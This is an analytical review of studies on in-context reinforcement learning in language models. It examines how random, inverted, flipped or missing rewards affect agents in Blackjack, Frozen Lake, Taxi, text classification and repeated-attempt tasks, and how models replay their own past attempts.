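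| PPO | 0.04 (0.96) | 1.47 (0.64) | 0.67 (0.47) | 34.69 (23.69) | −100 (0) |
| DQN | −0.04 (0.95) | 1.56 (0.74) | 0.61 (0.48) | 36.84 (26.06) | −100 (0) |
| A2C | −0.02 (0.92) | 1.24 (0.58) | 0.62 (0.48) | 34.96 (23.56) | −100 (0) |

The paper's text gives the no-history score in Blackjack as −0.09 in one place and −0.7 in another. The −0.7 is probably a misprint, since the same passage describes the agent as only slightly worse than the trained ones.

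The standard deviations measure how much scores varied by chance between test games, not how much they would vary if the agent were trained again. All the test games in a condition used the log from the same training games, and Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger report no repeated training runs. A different log might have led to a different score, so we don't know whether the differences between conditions are larger than the differences between training runs within a condition would be.

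### Blackjack: a gain that may be mostly luck

The averages and standard deviations imply that the agent won 56 of 100 games with true rewards, 39 with random rewards and 40 with no history. Random rewards removed the agent's gain from experience but left it little worse off than with no history, as they would a sound learner.

PARL's gain in Blackjack is doubtful. The game favors the dealer, so even a good player loses slightly on average. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) trained several kinds of players on the same game, and the best ones averaged about −0.05 and won 43% of their games. PARL's average of 0.20 is far above this. An average over 100 games is typically off by about 0.09, so the high score is more likely due to luck than to skill. If the agent's real average was near −0.05, true rewards gave it almost no gain that random or wrong rewards could remove.

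The training curves are even noisier. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger report that the average reward with true history rose from −0.8 to 0.6, but each point on this chart averages only five games, and luck alone typically moves such an average by about 0.4. If the chart for random rewards uses similar smoothing, its −0.5 should also be read with caution, especially since the agent later scored −0.12 in the test games.

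### Frozen Lake: the same hole every time

Of the three games, experience with true rewards clearly helped only in Frozen Lake. This makes sense because the prompt doesn't show where the holes are, so the agent can find them only by falling in.

The agent with random rewards did not play at random, however. On the game's standard map, a player who moves at random lasts about 7.7 moves on average, and the length varies a lot from game to game. The agent with random rewards averaged 3.86 moves with a standard deviation of only 0.46, so nearly all its games must have been about four moves long. In a sample log from the paper, the agent takes the same route three times in a row, moving right three times and then down into a hole. The agent with random rewards probably settled on this route or a similar one.

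The agent should have been able to avoid the hole. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger describe changing only the rewards, so the log presumably still showed the game ending whenever the agent moved down from the top right corner. The task description puts the goal in the bottom right corner, so the agent must have been falling into a hole. But with random rewards, a four-move route to a hole appears to earn 2 points on average, while the true reward for reaching the goal is only 1. An agent that judged the route by the rewards it was shown would have had little reason to look for another.

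No agent can score below zero in Frozen Lake, so the game can't show whether random rewards do any harm beyond removing the benefit of experience.

The comparison with the trained agents is also unreliable, because PARL seems to have played an easier version of the game. According to Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, the official description of the game, an agent on the default ice moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways. The goal is six moves from the start, and each move has at most a two-thirds chance of bringing the agent closer, so the chance of arriving in six moves is at most (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. PARL's agent arrived in 66% of games, with an average length of 6.37 moves. The trained agents took about 35 moves, as expected on slippery ice, and fell short of the score of 0.74 that *Dyna-T* (2022) treats as solving the game.

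If PARL's lake was hardly slippery, an agent that repeated its route would get the same result nearly every time. Its 100 failures would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to 100.

### Taxi: worse than random

No agent delivered a passenger in Taxi, since a delivery would have ended the game before the 100-step limit. Each step therefore cost either 1 point or 10. A game with k illegal attempts to pick up or drop off the passenger scores

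−(100 + 9k),

so the average scores reveal how often each agent made such attempts.

| Player | Average score | Illegal attempts per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, DQN and A2C | −100 | 0 |
| Uniformly random player (calculated) | about −400 | about 33 |
| PARL, no history | −568.9 | 52 |
| PARL, true rewards | −696.6 | 66 |
| PARL, random rewards | −807.5 | 79 |

Picking up and dropping off are two of the six actions, so a random player would choose one of them a third of the time, and nearly all of these attempts would be illegal. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger did not run a random player, although this baseline takes little compute. *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (2025) does include one in its tests on Frozen Lake and other games. A random player's score would typically vary by about 42 points between games, so it would almost never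 be as low as any of the three PARL averages.

With random rewards in Taxi, the agent spent nearly four in five steps on attempts that each lost it 10 points. This differs from the uniform-like failures in bandit games, where an agent spreads its choices evenly.

The trained agents scored −100 by never trying to pick up or drop off a passenger. *Neural DNF-MT* reports that PPO, one of the algorithms used to train them, can solve the game but also learns to avoid pickups and drop-offs when its settings are wrong. Still, an agent could improve greatly just by learning to avoid these attempts, which usually lose 10 points each. The log with true rewards must have contained many examples of this penalty. Yet the agent that read it attempted illegal pickups or drop-offs in two-thirds of its steps, so it used even correct rewards badly.

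Compared with the agent with no history, the score was 128 points lower when the agent had a log with true rewards, and another 111 points lower when the rewards were random. Luck in the test games can't explain gaps this large, because each average is typically off by about 10 points or less. So more than half of the total drop came with a log whose rewards were correct. The training curve is consistent with this. The agent avoided most penalties at first, but its scores got worse as the log grew, even when a script described each situation in words.

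One likely reason is that the model copied its own past behavior. In the sample Taxi log, the taxi starts two squares below its passenger. The agent drives away to the right and tries to pick up the passenger in the wrong place four times in its first 11 steps. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so a log full of failed pickups may lead to more of them, even with a reward of −10 beside each one. Frozen Lake offers some support for this, since the agent there repeated a failing route early in training and kept to a successful one once it had found it.

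The log's length and variety may also have made it hard to use. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger suggest that long histories add noise, and propose showing the model only the most relevant past games. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also used Frozen Lake, GPT-4 had trouble drawing general lessons from many differing attempts until the prompt told it which concepts to use. The Taxi log would have been far longer, with 10,000 steps at 100 steps per game. That is probably more text than GPT-4o can read at once, so the agent may have seen only part of it.

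The further drop under random rewards has at least two possible explanations. The model may have treated the rewards as accurate. In the task description, 20 points means a delivery, so a failed pickup marked +20 could look like a success. Alternatively, since each agent wrote its own log, the agent with random rewards may simply have had more bad actions to copy. Separating these explanations would require giving the model the same log twice and changing only the rewards.

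### Why a large game makes wrong rewards costly

Taxi has 400 situations that can occur during play, with six actions in each, or 2,400 combinations. Even the full training log would contain only about four results per combination if they were spread evenly, compared with 20 per arm in the five-armed bandit game. An agent that keeps repeating itself spreads them very unevenly.

Suppose that the log contains one result for each action in some situation, and that the rewards are random. The chance that at least one action shows +20 is

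1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.91.

An agent that trusts its log will therefore nearly always find an action that seems to have delivered the passenger. If it had 20 results for each action, the averages would typically be within 3 points of the true mean of the random rewards, while a single result is typically off by almost 13. A careful agent could then notice that the rewards hardly depend on what it does. In Taxi it rarely has enough results to notice this, and each bad choice can take it to another situation it knows just as little about.

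This explains how random rewards can prevent learning, but not why the agent played worse than random. If it had only chosen the action with the highest reward in each situation, its choices would have been arbitrary and it would have scored about −400. To score −807.5, it must have favored the pick-up and drop-off actions across situations, either from copying or from believing the false deliveries were real.

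The size of the game, which Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger suggest as the reason Taxi went so badly, also can't explain the result alone. Blackjack has almost as many situations as Taxi. The Farama Foundation's description allows up to 360 combinations of the player's total, the dealer's card and whether the player has a usable ace. With about 1.5 decisions per game, the Blackjack log contained only about 150 decisions, so most combinations of cards and action never appeared in it. But GPT-4o could already play Blackjack. It could stop at 20 whatever happened the last time it did so, and mistakes have little time to add up in a game that lasts only one or two decisions.

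Someone who understood Taxi could manage with a log of only a few entries in the same way. A single −10 for a pickup in an empty square would show them that pickups fail wherever the passenger is absent, and this rule covers most of the 400 situations. GPT-4o did not apply such a rule reliably, even with true rewards in its prompt and a map of the streets.

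## Missing, inverted and partly flipped verdicts in text classification

In text classification, a misleading reward can't lead the model into a situation it knows little about, as it could in Taxi, because the model makes one guess, receives one verdict and moves on to an unrelated query. *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the first version of Monea and colleagues' paper on the bank message task, compared true verdicts with partly flipped, inverted and missing ones. True verdicts helped, but so did the model's past guesses without any verdicts. The largest gain came when a program removed the wrong guesses before the model saw them.

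Monea and colleagues ran the comparison on Banking77, the bank message task with 77 labels, and CLINC150, which has 150 labels for requests such as updating a calendar. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, worked through 10,000 queries per task without seeing a list of the labels. They prompted it to use previous feedback to make better predictions, and every 500 queries they tested it on 500 separate ones.

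### Three ways to build the prompt

The simplest procedure, Naive, is the basic ICRL loop. The program saves every query, guess and verdict, and shows the model the whole record before each new guess.

In Naive+, the program saves a guess only if it was right. Stochastic (called Explorative in the first version of the paper) does this too, but shows the model only part of the record. For each new query, the program includes each stored success with a probability of 10%. Once 5,000 successes are stored, the model sees about 500 of them, a different set each time.

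The random selection of examples makes the model explore. A label can enter the record only if the model guesses it, and a model that always reads the same examples tends to keep guessing the same few labels. Language models are sensitive to which examples are in their prompt, so changing the examples makes the guesses more varied.

Naive+ gets its variety from a higher temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often. Monea and colleagues set the temperature to 2.0 for Naive+ and 1.0 for Stochastic. At lower temperatures, Naive+ was more stable but stopped improving sooner.

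The table shows Llama's accuracy with true verdicts on all five tasks in the study. The last column is for ordinary in-context learning.

| Task | Labels | Start | Naive | Naive+ | Stochastic | Right labels given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 17.2% | 10.4% | 64.8% | 66.0% | 84.6% |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 24.6% | 29.2% | 83.6% | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| NLU (commands to a home robot) | 68 | 33.8% | 32.2% | 57.8% | 70.6% | 84.4% |
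| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 47.6% | 41.2% | 74.4% | 83.6% | 87.2% |
| TREC-fine (narrower types) | 50 | 23.8% | 29.0% | 61.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |

Naive ended below its starting accuracy on three tasks and gained about five points on the other two. Removing the wrong guesses made by far the largest difference. Showing a random tenth of the successes added another 9 to 13 points on three tasks, but made little difference on Banking77 and CLINC150.

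### What wrong verdicts did

Monea and colleagues then ran Naive and Stochastic with different kinds of feedback. Except in the rows for successes only and failures only, the program kept every guess, right or wrong, and Stochastic drew its random tenth from them. Naive with successes only is the same as Naive+.

| What the record contains | Banking77, Stochastic | Banking77, Naive | CLINC150, Stochastic | CLINC150, Naive |
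|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start) | 17.2% | about 15% | 24.6% | 9.2% |
| Successes only | 66.0% | 64.8% | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| All guesses, true verdicts | 45.8% | 18.4% | 58.2% | 17.0% |
| All guesses, 10% of verdicts flipped | 39.4% | 17.4% | 58.6% | 14.6% |
| All guesses, inverted verdicts | 28.2% | 9.8% | 44.8% | 9.8% |
| All guesses, no verdicts | 30.8% | 3.4% | 38.8% | 5.6% |
| Failures only | 21.4% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 8.2% |

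The two procedures are hard to compare directly because all the Naive runs in this experiment used a temperature of 2.0. That temperature is why they start lower, and why Naive with true verdicts ends at 18.4% on Banking77 here but at 10.4% in the previous table.

Small differences within a column may also be due to chance, because each figure comes from 500 test queries, and under Stochastic the model answered all of them with the same random selection of examples in its prompt. The number of mistakes over all 10,000 queries is a steadier measure. Stochastic's accuracy on Banking77, calculated from these counts, was 41% with true verdicts, 37% with a tenth of them flipped, 30% with inverted verdicts and 29% with none. On CLINC150 it was 53%, 52%, 41% and 34%, in the same order.

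Flipping a tenth of the verdicts did little harm. Stochastic lost six points of final accuracy on Banking77 and none on CLINC150, where it made only 122 more mistakes over the whole run. This is roughly as expected, since an agent needs only about 1.6 times as much evidence at that flip rate. Naive also lost little, because it had hardly learned anything from true verdicts.

Monea and colleagues conclude from what they describe as an initial experiment that ICRL has some robustness to noisy feedback. They tested only one flip rate, and the damage should grow quickly at higher ones. They also flipped verdicts only when the program kept every guess, not in the successes-only version, which worked best and which people would be most likely to use.

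### What the model learned without verdicts

Monea and colleagues call the learning from inverted or missing verdicts "relatively minimal". This is true of Naive, which ended below its starting accuracy or barely above it. But Stochastic gained 11 to 20 points, which is small only compared with the 49 and 57 points it gained from successes alone.

A better comparison is Stochastic with true verdicts, which keeps the same kind of record and gained 29 points on Banking77 and 34 on CLINC150. Without verdicts, it gained about 14 points on both. The model therefore got a little under half of its improvement from seeing only past queries and its own guesses, many of which were wrong.

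To explain how a model can improve by reading its own unmarked guesses, Monea and colleagues point to earlier findings that examples from the right domain help a model even when their labels are unreliable. The guesses may also show the model what the labels are. The program constrained the model's output, presumably to the valid labels, so each past guess would have shown the model a real category name, even when it was wrong for the query. After a few hundred guesses, the model would have seen much of the list that its instructions left out.

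This kind of help depends on the labels having meaningful names. Monea and colleagues also tested abstract labels, which don't describe the category, and gave the model only true verdicts. With no examples to start from, Llama's accuracy under Stochastic rose from 1.8% to 35.0% on the abstract version of Banking77, and from 3.0% to 83.8% on the abstract version of TREC. A model can't work out what a meaningless label stands for without evidence of which guesses were right, so here it must have learned from the feedback. Monea and colleagues did not run the abstract tasks with inverted or missing verdicts, which would better test what a model can learn from the examples alone.

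The results with inverted verdicts are harder to explain. Relying on these verdicts should have made a model do worse than it did with no verdicts, while ignoring them should have made little difference. With inverted verdicts, Stochastic did about as well as with none on Banking77, but on CLINC150 it did better by six points at the end and by seven over the whole run. There are two possible explanations, though neither has direct support. Each verdict repeats the label it judges, which may make the label names more prominent. The model may also have detected that sensible answers were regularly called wrong.

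Still, the model did use the verdicts. Under Stochastic, inverting them lowered final accuracy by 18 points on Banking77 and 13 on CLINC150. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, found that inverting or removing the rewards barely changed the improvement.

How the program builds the prompt can also determine whether the examples help or harm. On Banking77 without verdicts, accuracy fell to 3.4% when the model saw its whole record and rose to 30.8% when it saw a random tenth. The higher temperature may account for some of this gap, but probably not most of it, since Naive did poorly at every temperature Monea and colleagues tried. A language model that reads all its own guesses without being told which were right seems likely to repeat the most common ones. With a random tenth, the same guesses don't dominate every prompt.

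### Why the model does better without its mistakes

When the program removed wrong guesses from the record, Stochastic's final accuracy rose by 20 points on Banking77 and 23 on CLINC150. The verdicts on those guesses were true, so the model did better without this accurate information.

Part of the explanation is that a wrong guess rules out only one label, while a right guess identifies the correct one. This would make wrong guesses nearly useless, but it doesn't explain why they do harm. The harm may arise because the model copies them despite the verdicts, as GPT-4o perhaps did in Taxi.

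*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this kind of copying in agents that call software tools. All six small models tested were more likely to write a call again after seeing it fail with an error message. The models' most likely next step was an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the prompt, and the content of the error message made little difference. Classification is a different task, but the same copying would explain why Naive kept guessing a few labels after hundreds of verdicts against them.

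*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including writing code and answering questions, and found the same benefit from keeping only successes. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku on one of these tasks, choosing among 49 diagnoses for simulated patients. Every method that used examples showed the model up to 16 of them.

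| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9% |
| The most recent cases, right or wrong, with verdicts | 55.1% |
| The most similar past cases, right or wrong, with verdicts | 54.0% |
| The most similar past cases that the model got right | 70.6% |

The last two methods searched for similar cases in the same way, so the gap of more than 16 points comes mainly from leaving out the mistakes. When Wu and colleagues showed the models only their wrong answers, marked as wrong, performance fell, sometimes below the level with no examples. The successes-only method also helped stronger models. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 70.6% to 92.0% on the diagnosis task. All the feedback in these experiments was correct.

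Some other kinds of learner can use failures, though. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, compared the procedures of Monea and colleagues with simple numerical algorithms on Banking77 and TREC. One of these algorithms, LinUCB, converts each query into a list of numbers and estimates from past results how likely each label is to be right. It updates its estimates after both failures and successes. Such algorithms often matched or outperformed the language models, at a much lower cost. The language models were the same small Llama and Qwen models that Monea and colleagues had used, and the verdicts were true, so the comparison adds no new evidence about wrong rewards. But it suggests that language models have trouble learning from failures because of how they read them.

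Newer models can sometimes learn from being told they were wrong, at least when they retry the same problem. *Seq@K* (2026) compared retries after a bare right-or-wrong verdict with the same number of independent attempts. On two sets of coding problems, the verdicts raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 17 to 26 points, because the model could work out why its code had failed. The verdicts changed the results of two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, by at most 3.3 points. On a benchmark graded against detailed criteria, the verdicts added one point on average across six models.

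This fits a suggestion by Monea and colleagues that models may learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly. The models in their experiments answered with a label and did not write out any reasoning. A misclassified bank message also gives a model less to work with than a failed program does, because the model has no error to trace and can only try another label.

### Flips that corrupt the filter

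When the program keeps only guesses marked correct, it discards any good guess mistakenly marked wrong, so the model never sees that error. But a wrong label mistakenly marked correct goes into the prompt as a success, with no failures beside it for comparison.

Simple arithmetic shows how many of these false successes to expect. Suppose the model's guesses are right with probability a, and each verdict is flipped with probability e. The program stores a right guess with probability a(1 − e) and a wrong one with probability (1 − a)e, so the share of stored successes that are really mistakes is

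(1 − a)e / [a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e].

At Llama's starting accuracy of 17.2% on Banking77, 100 guesses would include about 17 right ones and 83 wrong ones. If a tenth of the verdicts were flipped, the program would store about 15 of the right guesses and 8 of the wrong ones, so about 35% of the stored successes would be wrong. At 66% accuracy, only about 5% of new entries would be wrong. The table extends this calculation to higher flip rates and to the language-model grader from Gupta and Joshi's survey, which accepted about a third of wrong answers. The results are all calculated, not measured in an experiment.

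| Errors in the verdicts | Wrong entries at 17.2% accuracy | Wrong entries at 66% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% flipped | 35% | 5% |
| 20% flipped | 55% | 11% |
| 30% flipped | 67% | 18% |
| Language-model grader | 66% | 17% |

By this formula, most of the new "successes" are wrong whenever the flip rate is higher than the model's accuracy. Filtering is therefore riskiest for a model that starts out weak, which also has the most to learn. Qwen2.5-7B started at 6.2% accuracy on Banking77, so with 10% of verdicts flipped, about 63% of its first stored successes would have been wrong.

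Later successes would dilute these early errors if the model still learned. In the successes-only run with true verdicts, Llama under Stochastic got 5,387 Banking77 queries right and 4,613 wrong. If it had learned equally fast with 10% of verdicts flipped, it would have stored about 4,848 true successes and 461 false ones, so about 9% of the full record would be wrong. This estimate is probably optimistic, because bad examples at the start would slow learning.

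We can only guess how much these errors would lower the model's accuracy. Under Stochastic, Llama improved even when every verdict was inverted, so that its wrong guesses were marked as correct. A record that is one-third wrong at first therefore seems unlikely to stop the model from learning altogether. But the successes-only version could lose more accuracy than the versions that Monea and colleagues tested with flipped verdicts, so their finding that 10% flips do little harm may not apply to it.

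Accepting wrong answers also does more harm here than rejecting right ones. A checker that rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one would slow the collection of examples without adding false ones to the record. The rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey was like this, so it would suit this procedure much better than the language-model grader. But systematic errors could still do damage. If a strict checker always rejected a label because of its format, no example of that label would ever reach the prompt. A lenient checker that always accepted a particular wrong label for a common type of query would keep adding false examples, and later successes would not dilute them.

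Another option is to try to correct the examples' labels before the model reads them. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) trained a method to do this for ten examples in a prompt. Accuracy was 78.4% when all the original labels were right and 76.2% at a noise rate of 50%. The test used ordinary in-context learning with a fixed set of examples, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on a record shaped by the model's own guesses.

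### Collapse onto one label

Even perfect verdicts don't guarantee a balanced record. Monea and colleagues found this when they tried to reduce the computation Stochastic needs. Stochastic builds a new prompt for every query, so the model has to process all the examples from scratch each time. A variant called Approximate keeps eight lists of examples and picks one at random for each query. When a guess is right, the program adds it to each list with a probability of 10%. New examples always go at the end, so the model can reuse most of its earlier computation. For Llama on Banking77, this cut the text the model had to process from about 102 million tokens to 0.54 million.

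Llama did almost as well with Approximate as with Stochastic. Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, improved at first. Then one of its eight lists became biased towards a single label, and whenever the program picked that list, the model gave that label regardless of the query. Over time the same bias appeared in the other lists, and accuracy fell sharply.

The bias may have spread because all eight lists drew on the same supply of successes. A model given a biased list always answers with one label, so it is right only when that label fits. All its successes therefore carry that label, and the program may add them to any of the lists. One biased list would make little difference at first, but as more lists became biased, a growing share of the new examples would have carried the favored label. Monea and colleagues report that the bias spread but did not test how, so this explanation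 is inferred from how the procedure works.

Every example in these lists was correct, so a better grader would not have helped. The lists were misleading because of what they left out. Phi recovered later in the Banking77 run, but Monea and colleagues consider such a recovery unlikely.

Keeping more lists did prevent the collapse, and Phi learned effectively with 32 or more. With 32 lists, the program picks each one for about 3% of queries, compared with 12.5% when there are eight, so a single biased list has less influence on what the model records next. Phi also learned well with Stochastic, gaining 46 points on Banking77. Stochastic draws a new selection of examples for every query, so an unlucky selection affects only one guess.

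## Wrong scores when a model retries the same task

When a model retries a task, its prompt contains earlier answers to the same question, so it can copy a good one. Song and colleagues report that models improve over many such attempts by learning from the score beside each answer. Kwon and colleagues changed the scores and found that the improvement hardly depended on them. Much of this disagreement seems to come from whether the scores gave the models information they couldn't work out on their own.

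### Improvement over many scored attempts

In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Song and colleagues tested models on several kinds of task. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. After each step, the same model with a different prompt rated whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, giving 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". The smaller GPT-4.1 mini worked on 30 tasks in the ScienceWorld simulator, where the scores were the points awarded for completing parts of a task.

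Scores for single steps can pinpoint the mistake in a failed attempt. In one sample prompt, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. A failed attempt starts with 9 + 10 = 19, which scores 3, and continues with 19 − 13 = 6, which also scores 3. It then adds 6 and 4 to get 10, which scores 0. The model only has to replace the last step with 6 × 4 = 24.

The table compares ICRL with methods that also make repeated attempts.

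| Method | What the prompt adds to the task | Game of 24 solved | ScienceWorld points (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | The model's written lessons from past attempts | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | Past attempts and the model's written criticism | 47% | 83 |
| ICRL, alternating instructions to explore and exploit | Past attempts and their scores | 90% | 88 |
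| ICRL, model chooses whether to explore or exploit | Past attempts and their scores | 84% | 87 |

These figures are running maximums, which means that each problem counts at its best result so far. If s(i, k) is the result of attempt k at problem i, the figure after n attempts at P problems is

(1/P) × Σᵢ max(s(i, 1), …, s(i, n)).

A running maximum can't fall, and repetition alone can raise it. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the Game of 24 problems with one ordinary try and 49% with Best-of-N, so repetition alone seems to account for 43 points of the gain. The remaining 41 points came when the model also had the record of attempts and scores.

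Results from a creative writing task give some evidence that the gain isn't an artifact of this measure. The model had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in a prescribed sentence. Song and colleagues used ICRL's 50th attempt in the comparison, rather than its best, but could use the highest-scoring passages from Best-of-N and Reflexion. A language-model judge still preferred the ICRL passage to the Best-of-N passage 93.8% of the time and to the Reflexion passage 59.5% of the time.

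But Best-of-N has neither past attempts nor scores in its prompt, so these comparisons don't show which of the two helped. To find out, Song and colleagues set every score to zero in one test. In another, they left the scores out and told the model only to try something different. They report worse performance in both cases, though they plot the results without giving numbers.

Neither test isolates the value of correct scores. In the Game of 24, a zero means 24 can no longer be reached, so a record full of zeros wrongly rules out good first steps. The drop could therefore come from false information as well as missing information. The other test changed the instructions along with the scores. Song and colleagues did not measure performance with random or inverted scores.

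The paper's best evidence for learning from scores comes from a test in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote abstracts for 30 papers, given their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it could not have known the real abstracts. The score was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. ICRL reached 0.59 after 200 attempts, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. Self-Refine, which uses no outside score, stopped at 0.45. ICRL may have gained partly by writing longer abstracts, which tend to cover more of the original wording, but the model would probably have had to learn from the scores that longer abstracts scored higher.

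Song and colleagues also tested whether scores affect a model's internal processing. They assigned random scores of 1 or 10 to past attempts in the prompt of Qwen3-32B, an open model, and examined 2,048 attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier text it draws on. In 597 heads, attention to an attempt varied with its score, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to high-scoring attempts and others to low-scoring ones. The scores evidently affect the model's attention, but this doesn't show how much they change its answers.

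### Changing the scores beside past attempts

Kwon and colleagues ran the missing test, comparing prompts that showed attempts with true, inverted, random or no scores. They used 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems. Each attempt at a programming problem is a complete program, scored by the share of tests it passes. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. The researchers repeated the whole experiment three times.

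All four versions did better than the same model with no history. Random or missing scores led to about the same results as true ones. With inverted scores, the model did slightly worse on the programming problems than with true ones, but still far better than with no history, so it can't have relied on its scores much.

The table shows how much better the model did on its last attempt with true scores than with random or missing ones. The differences are in percentage points of tests passed for programming and in simulator points for ScienceWorld. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

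| Tasks | True minus random scores | True minus no scores |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | 3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |
| MBPP+ | 2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | 1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | 2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |

All the intervals include zero, but they are also compatible with a benefit of 7 to 13 points from true scores. With 40 tasks per set, the experiment can rule out a very large benefit but not a moderate one. Kwon and colleagues saw a gap between true and inverted scores, but did not run this analysis on that comparison.

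In this experiment the attempts also differed between versions, because each agent built its own record. So Kwon and colleagues ran a second experiment that gave the model five fixed attempts at each problem and changed only the scores. They used 30 problems from each programming set and six models, for 360 problem-model pairs. When a history of attempts improved results over no history, they called the improvement reward-sensitive if true scores beat both random and inverted scores, and reward-agnostic otherwise.

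| Model (60 problems each) | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 of the 147 improvements were reward-sensitive, which is too few to be explained by irrelevant scores alone. If the scores made no difference and no two versions ever tied, true scores would still come first by luck in at least a third of the improvements, or about 49.

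The likely explanation is that ties are common. Short programs often pass all their tests or fail in the same way, and a tie between true scores and random or inverted ones counts as reward-agnostic. In these cases the model improved without needing correct scores. But once a model passes every test with every version of the scores, the comparison can't detect any further benefit from true ones. The 14 is also weak evidence by itself, because some of those cases could be luck.

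Five past attempts with true scores gave no benefit in 213 cases (59%), and the share was 83% for the two smallest models. These cases can't show whether a model uses scores. Some of the problems may have been so easy or so hard for the model that nothing in the prompt could change the result.

Scores seemed to matter more when the agent built its own record of attempts. In that setting, half of the MBPP+ problems that improved were reward-sensitive. Much of this could be luck, but small effects can also build up, because the model's response to one score changes the attempts it sees later.

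### How often the model repeats an earlier attempt

If the scores have little effect, the improvement has to come from the attempts themselves. Kwon and colleagues measured how strongly past attempts influence the model by looking for replay, where the model repeats an attempt already in its prompt. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten past attempts at a programming problem and tracked the attempts with the lowest and highest scores.

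They first measured how likely the model was to write a given attempt τ* again. With M as the set of attempts in the prompt and q as the task, they calculated

ΔLOO = log p(τ* | q, M) − log p(τ* | q, M without τ*),

averaged over the tokens of the program. LOO stands for "leave one out". A positive value means that showing the attempt makes the model more likely to write it again.

| Scores in the prompt | ΔLOO, worst attempt | ΔLOO, best attempt |
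|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| True | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| Random | 0.417 | 0.153 |
| All zero | 0.407 | 0.147 |
| Inverted for this attempt only | 0.474 | 0.146 |
| All inverted | 0.494 | 0.151 |

Showing the model the worst attempt without any scores raised that attempt's log-probability by 0.416 per token, making each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. Showing the best attempt raised its log-probability less, perhaps because it was already closer to what the model would have written.

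True scores made the worst attempt less likely and the best one more likely, as rewards would for a reinforcement learning agent. Inverted scores had the opposite effect. Random scores left the worst attempt almost exactly as likely as it was without scores, as they should for a sound learner.

Kwon and colleagues estimate that the scores have about 14% as much influence as the attempt. They divide the largest shift in their main comparison, 0.058, by the attempt's effect, 0.416. The percentage depends on which prompts are compared. Inverting every score moved the worst attempt by 0.078 relative to no scores, which is about 19% of the attempt's effect. The gap between all true and all inverted scores is 0.134, or about 32%. The scores therefore have a smaller effect than the attempt, but not a negligible one.

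A change in probability doesn't necessarily change what the model writes, so Kwon and colleagues also generated 500 programs under each condition and counted how many matched an earlier attempt. They compared the programs' structure, ignoring superficial differences such as spacing. The last column below counts matches with any of the ten attempts. Where it has two values, the first is from the run that changed the worst attempt and the second from the run that changed the best one.

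| Prompt | Worst attempt | Best attempt | Any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| All scores set to zero | 2.3% | 1.7% | about 27% |
| Instruction to try something different | 2.4% | 2.3% | about 30% |
| Attempt moved to the end | 3.2% | 13.2% | 29.4% / 41.9% |
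| Five extra copies of the attempt | 3.5% | 22.8% | 32.1% / 45.4% |
| Model writes a short thought first | 1.3% | 5.7% | about 28% |

About 16% of the model's programs matched one of the ten attempts even when it hadn't seen them, presumably because short problems have few natural solutions. Showing it the attempts with their true scores raised this to 30.5%. The model kept repeating attempts even when all of them were marked as complete failures, with the match rate falling only to about 27%. Telling it to try a different direction had almost no effect.

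Small differences in this table could be due to chance. With 500 programs, a rate of 3% is typically off by about 0.8 percentage points, and the rate when the best attempt is placed last is 13.2% in the main text but 14.9% in the appendix. The effect of position is far larger than these discrepancies. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt, without changing its score, more than quadrupled how often it was replayed.

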